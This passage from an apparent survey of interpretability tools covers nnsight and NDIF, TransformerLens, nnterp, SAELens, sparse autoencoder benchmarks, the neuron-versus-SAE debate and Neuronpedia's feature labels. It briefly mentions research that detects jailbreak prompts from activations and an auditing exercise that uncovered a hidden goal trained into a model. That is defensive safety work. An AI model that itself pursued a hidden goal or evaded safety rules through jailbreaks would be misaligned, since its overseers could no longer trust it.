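In June 2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed four main models. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B were "hot", which appears to mean loaded and ready. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, were "warm", so users presumably had to wait for them to load. NDIF lacked the memory to keep both of these loaded. It had one machine with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs and about 1.1 terabytes of GPU memory, and six older machines with four A40 GPUs each. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 0.8 terabytes at 16-bit precision, which leaves too little room on the H200 machine for DeepSeek-R1.

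Users can also ask NDIF to load other open models, including intermediate versions saved during training. In April, NDIF's page *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* listed OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell among its examples.

The service is free, but NDIF's *The Fabric* restricts it to research and educational users who have a US affiliation or a collaborator with one. People elsewhere can use nnsight on their own hardware. NDIF recommends developing a method on a small local model and then running the same code on a large one. It also offers a web application, Workbench, for people who don't program.

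NDIF has narrowed the gap its developers measured, but hasn't closed it. Its largest models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the two large models in the evaluation research came out later. It also doesn't help with closed models such as Claude or GPT. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say it is technically feasible for companies to offer the same kind of access without revealing their weights, and encourage them to do so.

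### Speed

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared nnsight with TransformerLens and two other libraries on a machine with four H100 GPUs. They timed how long each library took to load a model and to patch activations on a batch of 32 sentences like the John and Mary one. The average times for nnsight and TransformerLens, in seconds, were:

| | GPT-2 XL | Gemma 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
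| Loading, TransformerLens | 9.0 | 21.6 | 20.6 |
| Loading, nnsight | 3.5 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Patching, TransformerLens | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.332 |
| Patching, nnsight | 0.073 | 0.227 | 0.335 |

TransformerLens took about three times as long to load a model, probably because it converted the weights to its own layout. Patching times were nearly the same for the two larger models, but TransformerLens took almost three times as long on GPT-2 XL. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that people with their own machine should choose a library for its features and ease of use.

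The NDIF team tested remote execution on the OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. On the team's own machine, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size, whereas NDIF already had the model loaded. Sending a patching experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay, so remote execution was slower for the smallest models and faster from about 3 billion parameters upwards. The team also compared NDIF with Petals, which spreads a model over volunteers' computers. The two were about equally fast at ordinary predictions, but NDIF was much faster at patching because Petals has to send the activations to the user's computer for editing and then back.

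These tests involved short prompts and single predictions. Researchers now often want activations from thousands of long, generated answers, and both libraries are slow at this. The vLLM-Lens developers generated 1,000 answers with a 30-billion-parameter OPT model and stored one layer's activations. Their tool was 10.6 times faster than nnsight running on vLLM and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. They acknowledge that tuning their tool on the same cluster may bias the result, and they didn't test NDIF. An unreleased version of nnsight matched their tool on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. The developers also found nnsight's intervention-graph approach hard to debug, but recommend nnsight or TransformerLens for experiments that need more than the residual stream.

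Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, call both libraries convenient but too slow for production, where companies may want to inspect activations while serving customers. Their system builds the inspection code into vLLM and can switch it on or off for each request.

### Every model has its own names

The two nnsight examples above patch the same place in two models, but the code differs. GPT-2's layers are at `model.transformer.h` and Llama's are at `model.model.layers`. The position also changes from 9 to 10 because Llama's tokeniser, unlike GPT-2's, adds a beginning token. Hugging Face lets each architecture follow its own conventions, and nnsight keeps them, so a researcher repeating an experiment on several model families may have to look up the names for each one.

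The form of a layer's output can also change between versions of Hugging Face's code. The developers' guide to nnsight zeroes the output of GPT-2's first layer with `output[0][:] = 0`, while the November 2026 front page uses `output[:] = 0`. The `[0]` used to be necessary because a layer returned a tuple whose first item was the activations. When a layer returns the activations directly, `[0]` selects the first text in the batch, so the old line zeroes the output for only that text and raises no error. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, reports that version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library made this change for Llama and Qwen models and caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

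Clément Dumas, a researcher at Université Paris-Saclay, wrote nnterp, a thin wrapper around nnsight, to deal with both problems. It gives the parts of each model common names, so that `layers`, `self_attn` and `mlp` mean the same thing in every model. The original names still work. A researcher can write `model.layers_output[5]` for GPT-2, Llama or Gemma and get the activations themselves, whether or not the layer returns a tuple. nnterp also includes some common methods, such as the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to a middle layer to see what the model would predict at that point.

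Whenever nnterp loads a model, it runs four checks:

- The outputs of the model's parts have the expected shapes.
- Each token's attention weights add up to 1, if the user has asked for them.
- Changing an activation changes the model's output.
- Skipping layers doesn't disturb the order of cause and effect in the run.

According to Dumas, the checks caught the 4.54 change on the day it came out. He describes them as sanity checks, not guarantees. For example, the shape check would not detect a swap between an attention layer and an MLP, because their outputs have the same shape.

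Dumas's abstract lists more than 50 model variants in 16 architecture families, though the paper later counts 21 families. The appendix lists 26 model classes that passed the tests, four of them without full support for attention weights. Access to those weights is the most fragile part of nnterp, because it switches to a slower version of Hugging Face's attention code and reads a variable inside it by name, which can fail if a new release renames the variable. The nnterp documentation recommends learning nnsight first, since anything complex still requires it. The paper describes running nnterp on NDIF as a future plan, but the documentation NDIF now hosts includes a remote option for the logit lens.

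### Two designs that have converged

Dumas argues that TransformerLens introduces a "numerical mismatch with the original models" by rewriting each architecture. His paper doesn't measure the mismatch. The corrections in TransformerLens's release notes partly support him, but some of the difference comes from the library's deliberate weight changes. The criticism also predates `TransformerBridge`, which adopted nnsight's central idea. Five months before `TransformerBridge`, nnterp had added common names to a library that already ran the original code.

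TransformerLens has standard names for much smaller parts of the model, including the queries, keys and values of each attention head. nnterp lacked these when Dumas published it, so its users had to find them through nnsight under each model's own names. TransformerLens can also rewrite the weights into a more readable form, which nnsight leaves to the researcher. nnsight works on networks for which nobody has written an adapter, including ones that researchers build themselves, and it can send experiments to NDIF. It can also skip layers and supply their output from an earlier run, which can stand in for starting in the middle of a model, something the bridge can't do.

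The main risk with `HookedTransformer` was that Nanda's implementation differed from the original. Now that both libraries run Hugging Face's code, an update to that code can change what an old script reads or edits. Anyone who wants others to reproduce an experiment therefore has to record the version of Hugging Face's library as well as the name of the model.

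## SAELens: training and sharing sparse autoencoders

TransformerLens and nnsight can give a researcher any activation in a model, but a list of 768 numbers is hard to interpret. For years, researchers had little success interpreting neurons one at a time by looking at the inputs that make each one fire. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers rated how interpretable the neurons of a small language model were on a 14-point scale. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

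Most researchers thought that individual neurons take part in many concepts because of superposition. A space with 768 dimensions has only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for many thousands that are nearly perpendicular. A model that stores each concept as a direction can therefore represent far more concepts than it has neurons, as long as only a few are present at once. The concepts then have to share neurons. SAELens trains sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are networks meant to recover the original directions.

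### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $h$, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write the basic version as

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

The first equation is the encoder and the second the decoder. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or on with some positive strength. Each column of $W_D$ is one feature's direction. Training adjusts the matrices and the bias vectors $b_E$ and $b_D$ to minimise

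$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the feature strengths and is weighted by $\lambda$. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features for every token, and the result would be no easier to read than the activation. Researchers usually aim for an L0 (the number of active features per token) of 20 to 200. Training uses no labels, so people (or language models) try to name each feature afterward by looking at the texts that activate it.

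As a side effect, the penalty makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths. Suppose an activation contains a single feature with strength 3 and a direction of length 1. The SAE's estimate $h$ minimises $(3-h)^2 + \lambda h$, which gives $h = 3 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 2.5 instead of 3, and a feature weaker than 0.5 gets an estimate of zero.

Two families of variants avoid this by replacing the penalty. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty and the 3 stays a 3. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, which lets a complicated token use more than $k$ features if simpler ones use fewer. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold $\theta$ for each feature:

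$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, a feature strength of 3 passes through unchanged and a strength of 0.4 becomes 0. The penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths. Because this count changes in whole-number steps, training has to use an approximate gradient.

Matryoshka SAEs deal with a different fault, feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a feature for each concept would have to switch on two features for the word "pig". It can save one by learning "pig" and "mammal other than a pig", and the pressure for sparsity rewards this. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a feature for words that begin with S might fire on 95 per cent of them and miss an arbitrary 5 per cent, because other features have absorbed those words. A Matryoshka SAE adds up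 the loss over several nested groups of features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left( \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \lambda \mathcal{S}_m \right)$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features alone and $\mathcal{S}_m$ is their sparsity penalty. Each group has to reconstruct the activation by itself. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) explain in *SynthSAEBench* that this pushes common, general concepts into the first features. If "mammal" is in the first group and "pig" only in a later one, the mammal feature also has to fire on pigs.

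### Training on one layer of GPT-2 small

Joseph Bloom, who started SAELens, trained one SAE for each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers. According to his model card, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, each has 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, which is 768 × 32 = 24,576. The encoder and decoder matrices each hold 768 × 24,576 numbers. With the two bias vectors, the total is

$$2 \times 768 \times 24{,}576 + 24{,}576 + 768 = 37{,}774{,}080$$

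or about 37.8 million parameters. GPT-2 small has about 124 million, so the twelve SAEs together are more than three times as large as the model they describe.

Bloom trained each SAE on 300 million tokens of web text. Storing the activations first would take 300 million tokens × 768 numbers × 4 bytes, or about 0.92 terabytes for one layer. SAELens streams them instead. It runs the language model on a batch of texts, puts the activations from the chosen hook point into a buffer, and draws shuffled batches from the buffer to train the SAE. Bloom's buffer held about 500,000 tokens, or 1.5 gigabytes, and the code refilled it whenever half the tokens had been used. Shuffling matters because neighbouring tokens in one text tend to have similar activations, and a batch made up of them would bias the SAE towards that text. With streaming, every new training run has to run the language model again,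 so someone comparing ten settings may do better to save the activations.

According to the SAELens guide *Training SAEs*, it is often best to switch off `center_writing_weights`, the TransformerLens setting that alters the residual stream, so that the SAE also works on activations from other software.

Most users never train anything. They load an SAE that someone else has published, which takes one call. This code continues the TransformerLens example with John, Mary and the milk:

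```python
from sae_lens import SAE

sae = SAE.from_pretrained(
    release="gpt2-small-res-jb", sae_id="blocks.5.hook_resid_pre"
)

x = cache["blocks.5.hook_resid_pre"][0, 10].cpu()
features = sae.encode(x)
strengths, indices = features.topk(5)
rebuilt = sae.decode(features)
```

The last lines find the five strongest features at the giver's name and rebuild the activation from all the active features. A researcher can then look up the features by number on Neuronpedia, or change a feature's strength, decode the result and patch it back into the model. The same call loads SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection for its Gemma models, and any SAE on Hugging Face that someone trained with SAELens. An SAE in SAELens is an ordinary PyTorch module, so it also accepts activations from nnsight or plain hooks.

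### From a training script to a library

Bloom wrote the first version, called `mats_sae_training`, in the winter of 2023–24 during MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy mentored him. He released the GPT-2 SAEs in February 2024. The code had a bug in "ghost gradients", a trick for reviving features that have stopped firing, but he judged the SAEs to be quite good anyway. Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin joined him as authors of the library, which is now hosted on Decode Research's GitHub account.

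New kinds of SAE appeared every few months, and the number of settings grew. Version 6 gave each architecture its own class with its own options because, for example, the settings for a JumpReLU SAE don't apply to a TopK one. The developers also separated the training code from the code that runs a language model, so researchers can train SAEs on activations from other kinds of model, such as vision models, and add their own architectures. People with older training scripts had to rewrite them for version 6.

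Two other open-source libraries do much the same job. Samuel Marks, Adam Karvonen and Aaron Mueller wrote dictionary_learning, which collects activations through nnsight and can train several SAEs side by side on the same activations, which suits people comparing architectures. The sparsify library, from the research group EleutherAI, is smaller, has few options and is built around TopK. It starts from a single command and gets activations through Hugging Face's code without writing them to disk, which suits very large models. SAELens offers the widest set of published SAEs through one loading call and has the closest ties to TransformerLens and Neuronpedia. It can also import SAEs from other libraries, so the choice of training library matters less.

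### Which SAE is better?

Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to check an SAE against. Developers used to compare reconstruction error at a given L0, often in the form of "loss recovered". This measures how well the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ its loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ its loss when the activation is all zeros. If these losses were, for example, 2.4, 2.7 and 12, the score would be (2.7 − 12) / (2.4 − 12), or about 0.97. This is close to the perfect score of 1, even though the reconstruction raises the model's loss by an eighth.

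Karvonen and colleagues, Bloom, Tigges, Chanin and Nanda among them, wanted tests closer to what people use SAEs for. SAEBench, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025, has eight:

| Test | What a good SAE does |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Its reconstructions barely disturb the model's predictions |
| Automated interpretability | A language model can describe a feature, then use the description to pick out texts that activate it |
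| Sparse probing | One or a few features are enough to detect a labelled concept, such as sentiment |
| Absorption | A feature for a first letter fires on all the words that begin with it |
| RAVEL | Editing features can convince the model that Paris is in Japan without changing the language spoken there |
| Unlearning | Suppressing features removes knowledge of biology and little else |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Switching off a few features makes a classifier of professions stop relying on gender |
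| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Switching off one concept's features harms the classifier for that concept only |

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs in seven architectures, using dictionary_learning rather than SAELens. They trained them on middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. On Gemma, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight tests at L0 values between 40 and 200, although they were worse at reconstruction than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction for every architecture but made feature absorption worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. The original ReLU design did worst on loss recovered. Matryoshka SAEs didn't keep their lead on spurious correlation removal (SCR) on Pythia, which may represent concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work.

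Chanin (2026), a co-author of the benchmark, examined its reliability in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by running its tests five times on the same published SAE, changing only the random seed. When TPP switched off 50 features, the average score was 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 before one run of each could tell them apart. With 500 features, both TPP and SCR scores fell as an SAE trained, so a researcher would conclude that training had made it worse. Chanin advises against using either test. Both are among the five tests that Matryoshka SAEs had won in 2025, so those two wins are now weak evidence.

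The other tests often fail to detect small differences. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in the number of nested groups, with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants better than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, including sparse probing with a single feature, the best variant was different for each seed. The most reliable test was a newer form of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Papers on SAE design often report gains about as small as the differences these tests can't detect, so some of the improvements that later work built on may have been noise.

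SynthSAEBench, an extension of SAELens, tests SAEs on artificial activations built from known features, since there is no list of the true concepts in a real model's activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate vectors of 768 numbers, each a sum of about 34 features drawn from 16,384 known directions. Some features form hierarchies, much as golden retrievers are a kind of dog and dogs a kind of animal. The researchers then train SAEs with 4,096 features, which takes 15 to 20 minutes on one high-end GPU, and measure how closely each learned feature's firings match those of its closest true feature. They use the F1 score, which combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of true occurrences that the feature detects, and is 1 for a perfect match.

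The best SAEs, again Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Ordinary classifiers trained on the same activations with the correct answers averaged 0.974. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick their features one at a time, had the best reconstruction of all, but their features matched the true ones poorly. When the true directions overlapped more, their reconstruction improved while their features got worse. Reconstruction, the measure developers had optimised for years, can therefore favour SAEs with worse features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found a similar problem on another artificial dataset, where three of four leading architectures explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features.

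Critics of SAEs often suspect that models don't store concepts as directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs fall short even on their data, where concepts are directions by construction, so the bottleneck is in how people design and train SAEs. Their experiment shows that training is one bottleneck, but not that it is the only one. Real models may also store some concepts in other ways, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they probably do.

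### DeepMind loses faith

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had done a lot of work on SAEs, and in March 2025 it published a test of whether they were useful for anything outside interpretability. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful user intent from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. Their baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction from labelled examples. They hoped that a classifier built on a few readable SAE features would pick up fewer accidental patterns than the probe, and so work better on unfamiliar prompts. To test this, they trained the classifiers on some jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules) and tested them on others.

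The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE loses some relevant information. The SAEs did help clean up the data by revealing that harmful and harmless prompts were formatted differently.

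Smith and colleagues acknowledge that one task is a narrow basis for judging a method, but other groups had similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that adding SAE probes to a set of standard methods brought no consistent gain. Simple baselines could also find accidental patterns in datasets, the one job SAEs had seemed especially good at. The group wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once it looked hard for a strong baseline. The DeepMind team stopped giving priority to SAE research and speculated that the field was over-invested in it.

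In December 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and would choose problems by their relevance to the safety of advanced AI. It would measure progress on concrete tasks and try simple methods first. The team described its own 2024 work on SAEs as a cautionary example, because months of improving reconstruction had taught it little about whether the method was useful.

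One reply is that SAEs need no labels, so they can turn up something nobody thought to look for, while a probe can find only what its labels describe. The DeepMind team agrees, and lists discoveries that SAEs helped to make, including a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model as an exercise, though searching the training data by meaning also worked well in that exercise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso want better architectures, and Smith and colleagues themselves saw Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging sign. Some of the disappointment may also not be specific to SAEs, since a task that a simple baseline solves offers little reason to use any elaborate interpretability method. This defends SAEs against rival methods, but it doesn't strengthen the case for using them on such tasks.

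A broader objection is that tying research to present-day tasks discourages the curiosity that leads to breakthroughs. The DeepMind team concedes that this might be true and says its members disagree about it, but it still thinks the typical interpretability researcher should move towards practical work.

### Back to neurons

Work published in 2026 questioned whether SAEs are needed at all. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped to find. He now attributes it to poor tools and faults in the old image model's architecture. In a preliminary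 audit of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B, he treated a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90 per cent had one main job, often with related offshoots. One neuron, for example, had started by detecting "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentage depends on how heavily weak activations are weighted and on what counts as one job.

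Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came out on 10 November. Although its first author, Tigges, by then at Goodfire, had helped write SAELens, the paper argues that researchers can often do without a learned dictionary. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model like Mixtral. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95 per cent accuracy. However, the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task fairly easy.

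Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, through Anthropic's Fellows programme. They looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds the word "John". In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

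In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap also test neurons on practical tasks. They report that neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Classifiers of this kind had also outperformed SAEs. Neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and they need no training.

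On 28 November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replied directly to the sparsity claim. It allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it needed roughly 4,600 neurons per layer, whereas an SAE typically describes an activation with 20 to 200 features. The comparison is loose, because an SAE's reconstruction also damages the model's predictions, but it suggests that even if neurons are readable, a researcher could still have far too many to read. The paper also found that Goodfire's model needed about 18 per cent of its active neurons under the same rule, not 7.8,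 once the count included an expert that processes every token.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), another reply, praises Goodfire's work but notes that nobody outside the AI companies can tell whether it carries over to their unpublished architectures. SAEs also cover more of a model than neurons of this kind, which exist only in the MLP layers. A researcher can train an SAE on the residual stream or on the output of an attention layer.

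### A library built around one method

The outcome of this dispute matters for SAELens but not for TransformerLens or nnsight, which give access to neurons as easily as to any other activation. If neurons are good enough for work on MLP layers, researchers studying those layers can skip training a sparse autoencoder with 38 million parameters on 300 million tokens, and have little need for SAELens.

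Newer trained methods also compete with sparse autoencoders. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method, developed at Anthropic, that turns an activation into a written description and then rebuilds the activation from the text. The researchers also released code and trained versions for open models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term project of decomposing models into interpretable parts, towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months.

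If the DeepMind team is right that SAEs are a tool for exploration and not a foundation for the field, SAELens would still have users. They would mostly load published SAEs, so the loading call would matter more than the training code. Version 6 makes it easier to add new architectures, and SynthSAEBench can test with little compute whether they are any better. Neuronpedia could adapt more quickly. In November 2026 it added GPT-2 small's plain MLP neurons to its list of releases for that model, which still includes Bloom's SAEs from 2024.

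## Neuronpedia: browsing and steering features in a web page

The file for a trained SAE contains only large matrices, which don't show what its thousands of features respond to. Neuronpedia gives each feature a web page with the texts that activate it, the words it promotes and, usually, a short label. Visitors can also steer a model in the browser and see how its answers change by adding a chosen direction to its activations.

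### From a game to a database

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for GPT-2 small's neurons. It combined code and data from OpenAI, which had used GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's neurons, with Neuroscope, Nanda's collection of the texts that most activate each neuron. Lin (2025) recounts in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that an early experiment became a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players read the texts that most activated a neuron and wrote an explanation, which a language model scored. Lin hoped to train models on the results to explain neurons accurately.

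Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. By this measure, the players did about as well as the 2023 version of GPT-4, though the scores also came from a language model.

The game served only one part of one research question, so Lin closed it in early 2024. Under Bloom's direction, the site became a service for SAE researchers. The relaunch post, *Announcing Neuronpedia*, reports more than 600,000 feature pages, including those for Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs. In March 2024 the site opened an API, which lets other programs use its data and models.

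In March 2025, Lin published Neuronpedia's code and data under the MIT licence, which allows almost any reuse. The data took up more than 4 terabytes and covered 11 models, with over 60 million features, 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations. Until then, the team had to spend engineering time adding each new research method to the site. Outside researchers could now write that code themselves, run a private copy with their own model, or replace one part, such as the server that runs the models. Lin thought the biggest risk was that outsiders would find the code too poorly documented to use, and expected the team to keep doing most of the work in the near term.

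### How a feature page is made

Neuronpedia's software first runs a fixed set of texts through the model. For Bloom's SAEs, it uses 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each (about 3.1 million tokens) from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The SAE converts the activation at each token into feature strengths. For each feature, the software keeps the passages where the feature fires most strongly and records its density, the share of tokens on which it fires.

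The next step is to find the words that the feature promotes. A feature is a direction $d$, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one column for every token in the vocabulary, so the product

$$d\,W_U$$

contains one number per token. In an invented model with two-entry vectors, let $d$ be (0.6, 0.8), the column for "Paris" (2, 1) and the column for "Rome" (1, −1). The feature then raises the logit of "Paris" by 2.0 and lowers that of "Rome" by 0.2 for each unit of strength. The page lists the ten highest and the ten lowest tokens. This calculation covers only the direct route from the feature to the output, and it ignores whatever later layers do with the feature. It is therefore more informative for features near the end of a model.

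A language model then writes an automated explanation, which is the label at the top of the page. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* describes its older method, which comes from OpenAI. This method gives the language model passages as a list of tokens, one per line with its activation beside it, and asks it to describe the pattern. EleutherAI instead keeps the passages as running text and marks the most active tokens with brackets. It built a cheaper process because earlier methods cost about $200,000.

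According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, some labels also have a score of up to 100. In OpenAI's method, a language model receives only the label and some passages, and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. The score depends on how well these predictions correlate with the real activations.

The score depends heavily on which passages are used. Suppose a feature fires on "cat", but only after a colour. Two of its strongest passages are "the blue cat sat" and "a white cat slept", with strengths of 9 and 8 on "cat" and 0 on the other words. If the feature's label is "the word 'cat'", the scoring model predicts 10 on "cat" in both passages and 0 elsewhere, and the correlation is 0.998. Adding "my old cat purred", where the feature doesn't fire but the model still predicts 10, lowers the correlation to 0.77. The strongest passages can't reveal the mistake, because the cat has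 a colour in all of them. Lin saw this happen in the game, where "the word 'cat'" often scored higher than a more accurate description.

### Reading one page

Feature 1026 of Bloom's layer 6 SAE has the identifier `gpt2-small@6-res-jb:1026`, which combines the names of the model and the SAE with the feature's number. Neuronpedia shows two labels for it. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "phrases that introduce or emphasize a specific point or concept", and GPT-4o mini wrote a narrower one about the word "namely" and the clarifications that come with it.

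The density is 0.018 per cent. If that is a share of the page's 3.1 million tokens, the feature fired on about 570 of them. Such a low density is more consistent with a feature for an uncommon word than with one for every phrase that introduces a point.

The most promoted word is "namely" at 0.88, followed by a string of odd symbols (part of how GPT-2 stores East Asian characters), then "yours" at 0.81, "forward" at 0.74 and "ours" at 0.71. The lowest tokens are "toggle" at −0.76 and fragments such as "redit" at −0.73. The top word, "namely", is independent evidence for the second label, because the older labelling method doesn't show the promoted words to the language model. The rest of the list looks close to noise. The highest value is barely larger in magnitude than the lowest, and "yours" and "forward" have no obvious connection to "namely".

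On a clearer page, the label and the promoted words agree. Neuronpedia labels the feature as references to neurons in the brain, and the promoted words begin with "neurons" at 3.47, "neuron" at 3.05 and "neuronal" at 2.27, and continue with "hippocampus" and "dopamine". The strongest negative value is −0.85, about a quarter the size of the largest positive value.

Feature 1026 is in the middle of a twelve-layer model, so it may affect the output mainly through later layers, and the list of promoted words leaves out those effects. To help decide between the two labels, a reader could use the box for testing new text to try one sentence with "namely", the same sentence with "specifically" and a third with neither. If the feature fires as strongly on "specifically" as on "namely", GPT-3.5's vaguer label is the better one.

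### How far to trust the labels

In 2024, *Announcing Neuronpedia* described the site's automatic explanations as "not currently amazing". The language models that write them have since improved, but the labels can still depend on which model wrote them. One feature in Google's Gemma 2B has three labels from the same method. GPT-4o mini's label is about economic agreements or negotiations, while those from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are about place names. The passage shown beside all three labels cites the journal *Science of the Total Environment*, which matches neither description.

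A label can also describe where a feature fires but miss what it does. GPT-4o mini labelled another feature on Neuronpedia as technical descriptions of user interfaces. The words this feature promotes most are "typical", "example" and "sample", along with the words for "example" in Chinese and Turkish. The label could still be right if the feature fires in software manuals just before an example, but a researcher who read only the label would not learn that the feature pushes the model towards giving one.

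In June 2025, Neuronpedia introduced a new labelling method to fix this problem. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, gives three cases where the old method failed:

- One feature promoted the names of cities. The old label was a mixture of locations, political words and code. The new method also shows the language model the promoted words, and the new label is "cities".
- Another feature fired just before the number 8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using the old method, called it "citation numbers". The new method lists the token that follows each strong activation, and the new label is "say 8". The promoted words were no help here, since they had nothing to do with 8.
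- A third feature had a 23-word label that was partly inaccurate. The new one is "sounds".

The developers picked these examples, and Lin's post doesn't include an overall comparison. The new method uses short answers and lists of tokens, so Lin expected that it might miss subtle patterns spread over longer texts, though the team had not yet found a case of this. Neuronpedia's page for the method, *np_max-act-logits*, shows that models still disagree. For the same feature in Gemma 2 2B, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "con" and GPT-4.1 nano wrote "science/tech". The passage beside them contains "non-consecutively", so Gemini seems to have labeled the string of letters and GPT the scientific subject. On another page, the label from OpenAI's o3 for a GPT-2 feature includes part of the instructions and reads like a line from its notes.

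The passages that activate a feature most strongly also depend on which texts are searched. Shone and Dunlap give this as one reason researchers gave up on interpreting individual neurons, citing work from 2021 in which the explanations changed with the dataset. SAE features have the same problem. A feature that seems to mark legal language in web pages may do something else in a conversation with a chatbot. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* (2025) therefore announced pages for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with the strongest examples from both chat and ordinary text.

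Better labelling methods can't help much when a neuron or feature has several meanings, because a single label has to cover all of them. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system that splits a neuron's activations into groups with different meanings, labels each group and revises the labels by checking them against the neuron's behaviour.

The same update from November 2025 replaced many labels for the Gemma 2 SAEs, using a prompt designed for newer models that reason before they answer. A paper that quotes a Neuronpedia label should therefore state which method and model produced it. More importantly, a label is a hypothesis about a feature, and readers can test it quickly by trying new text and by steering the feature.

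### Search, the API and steering

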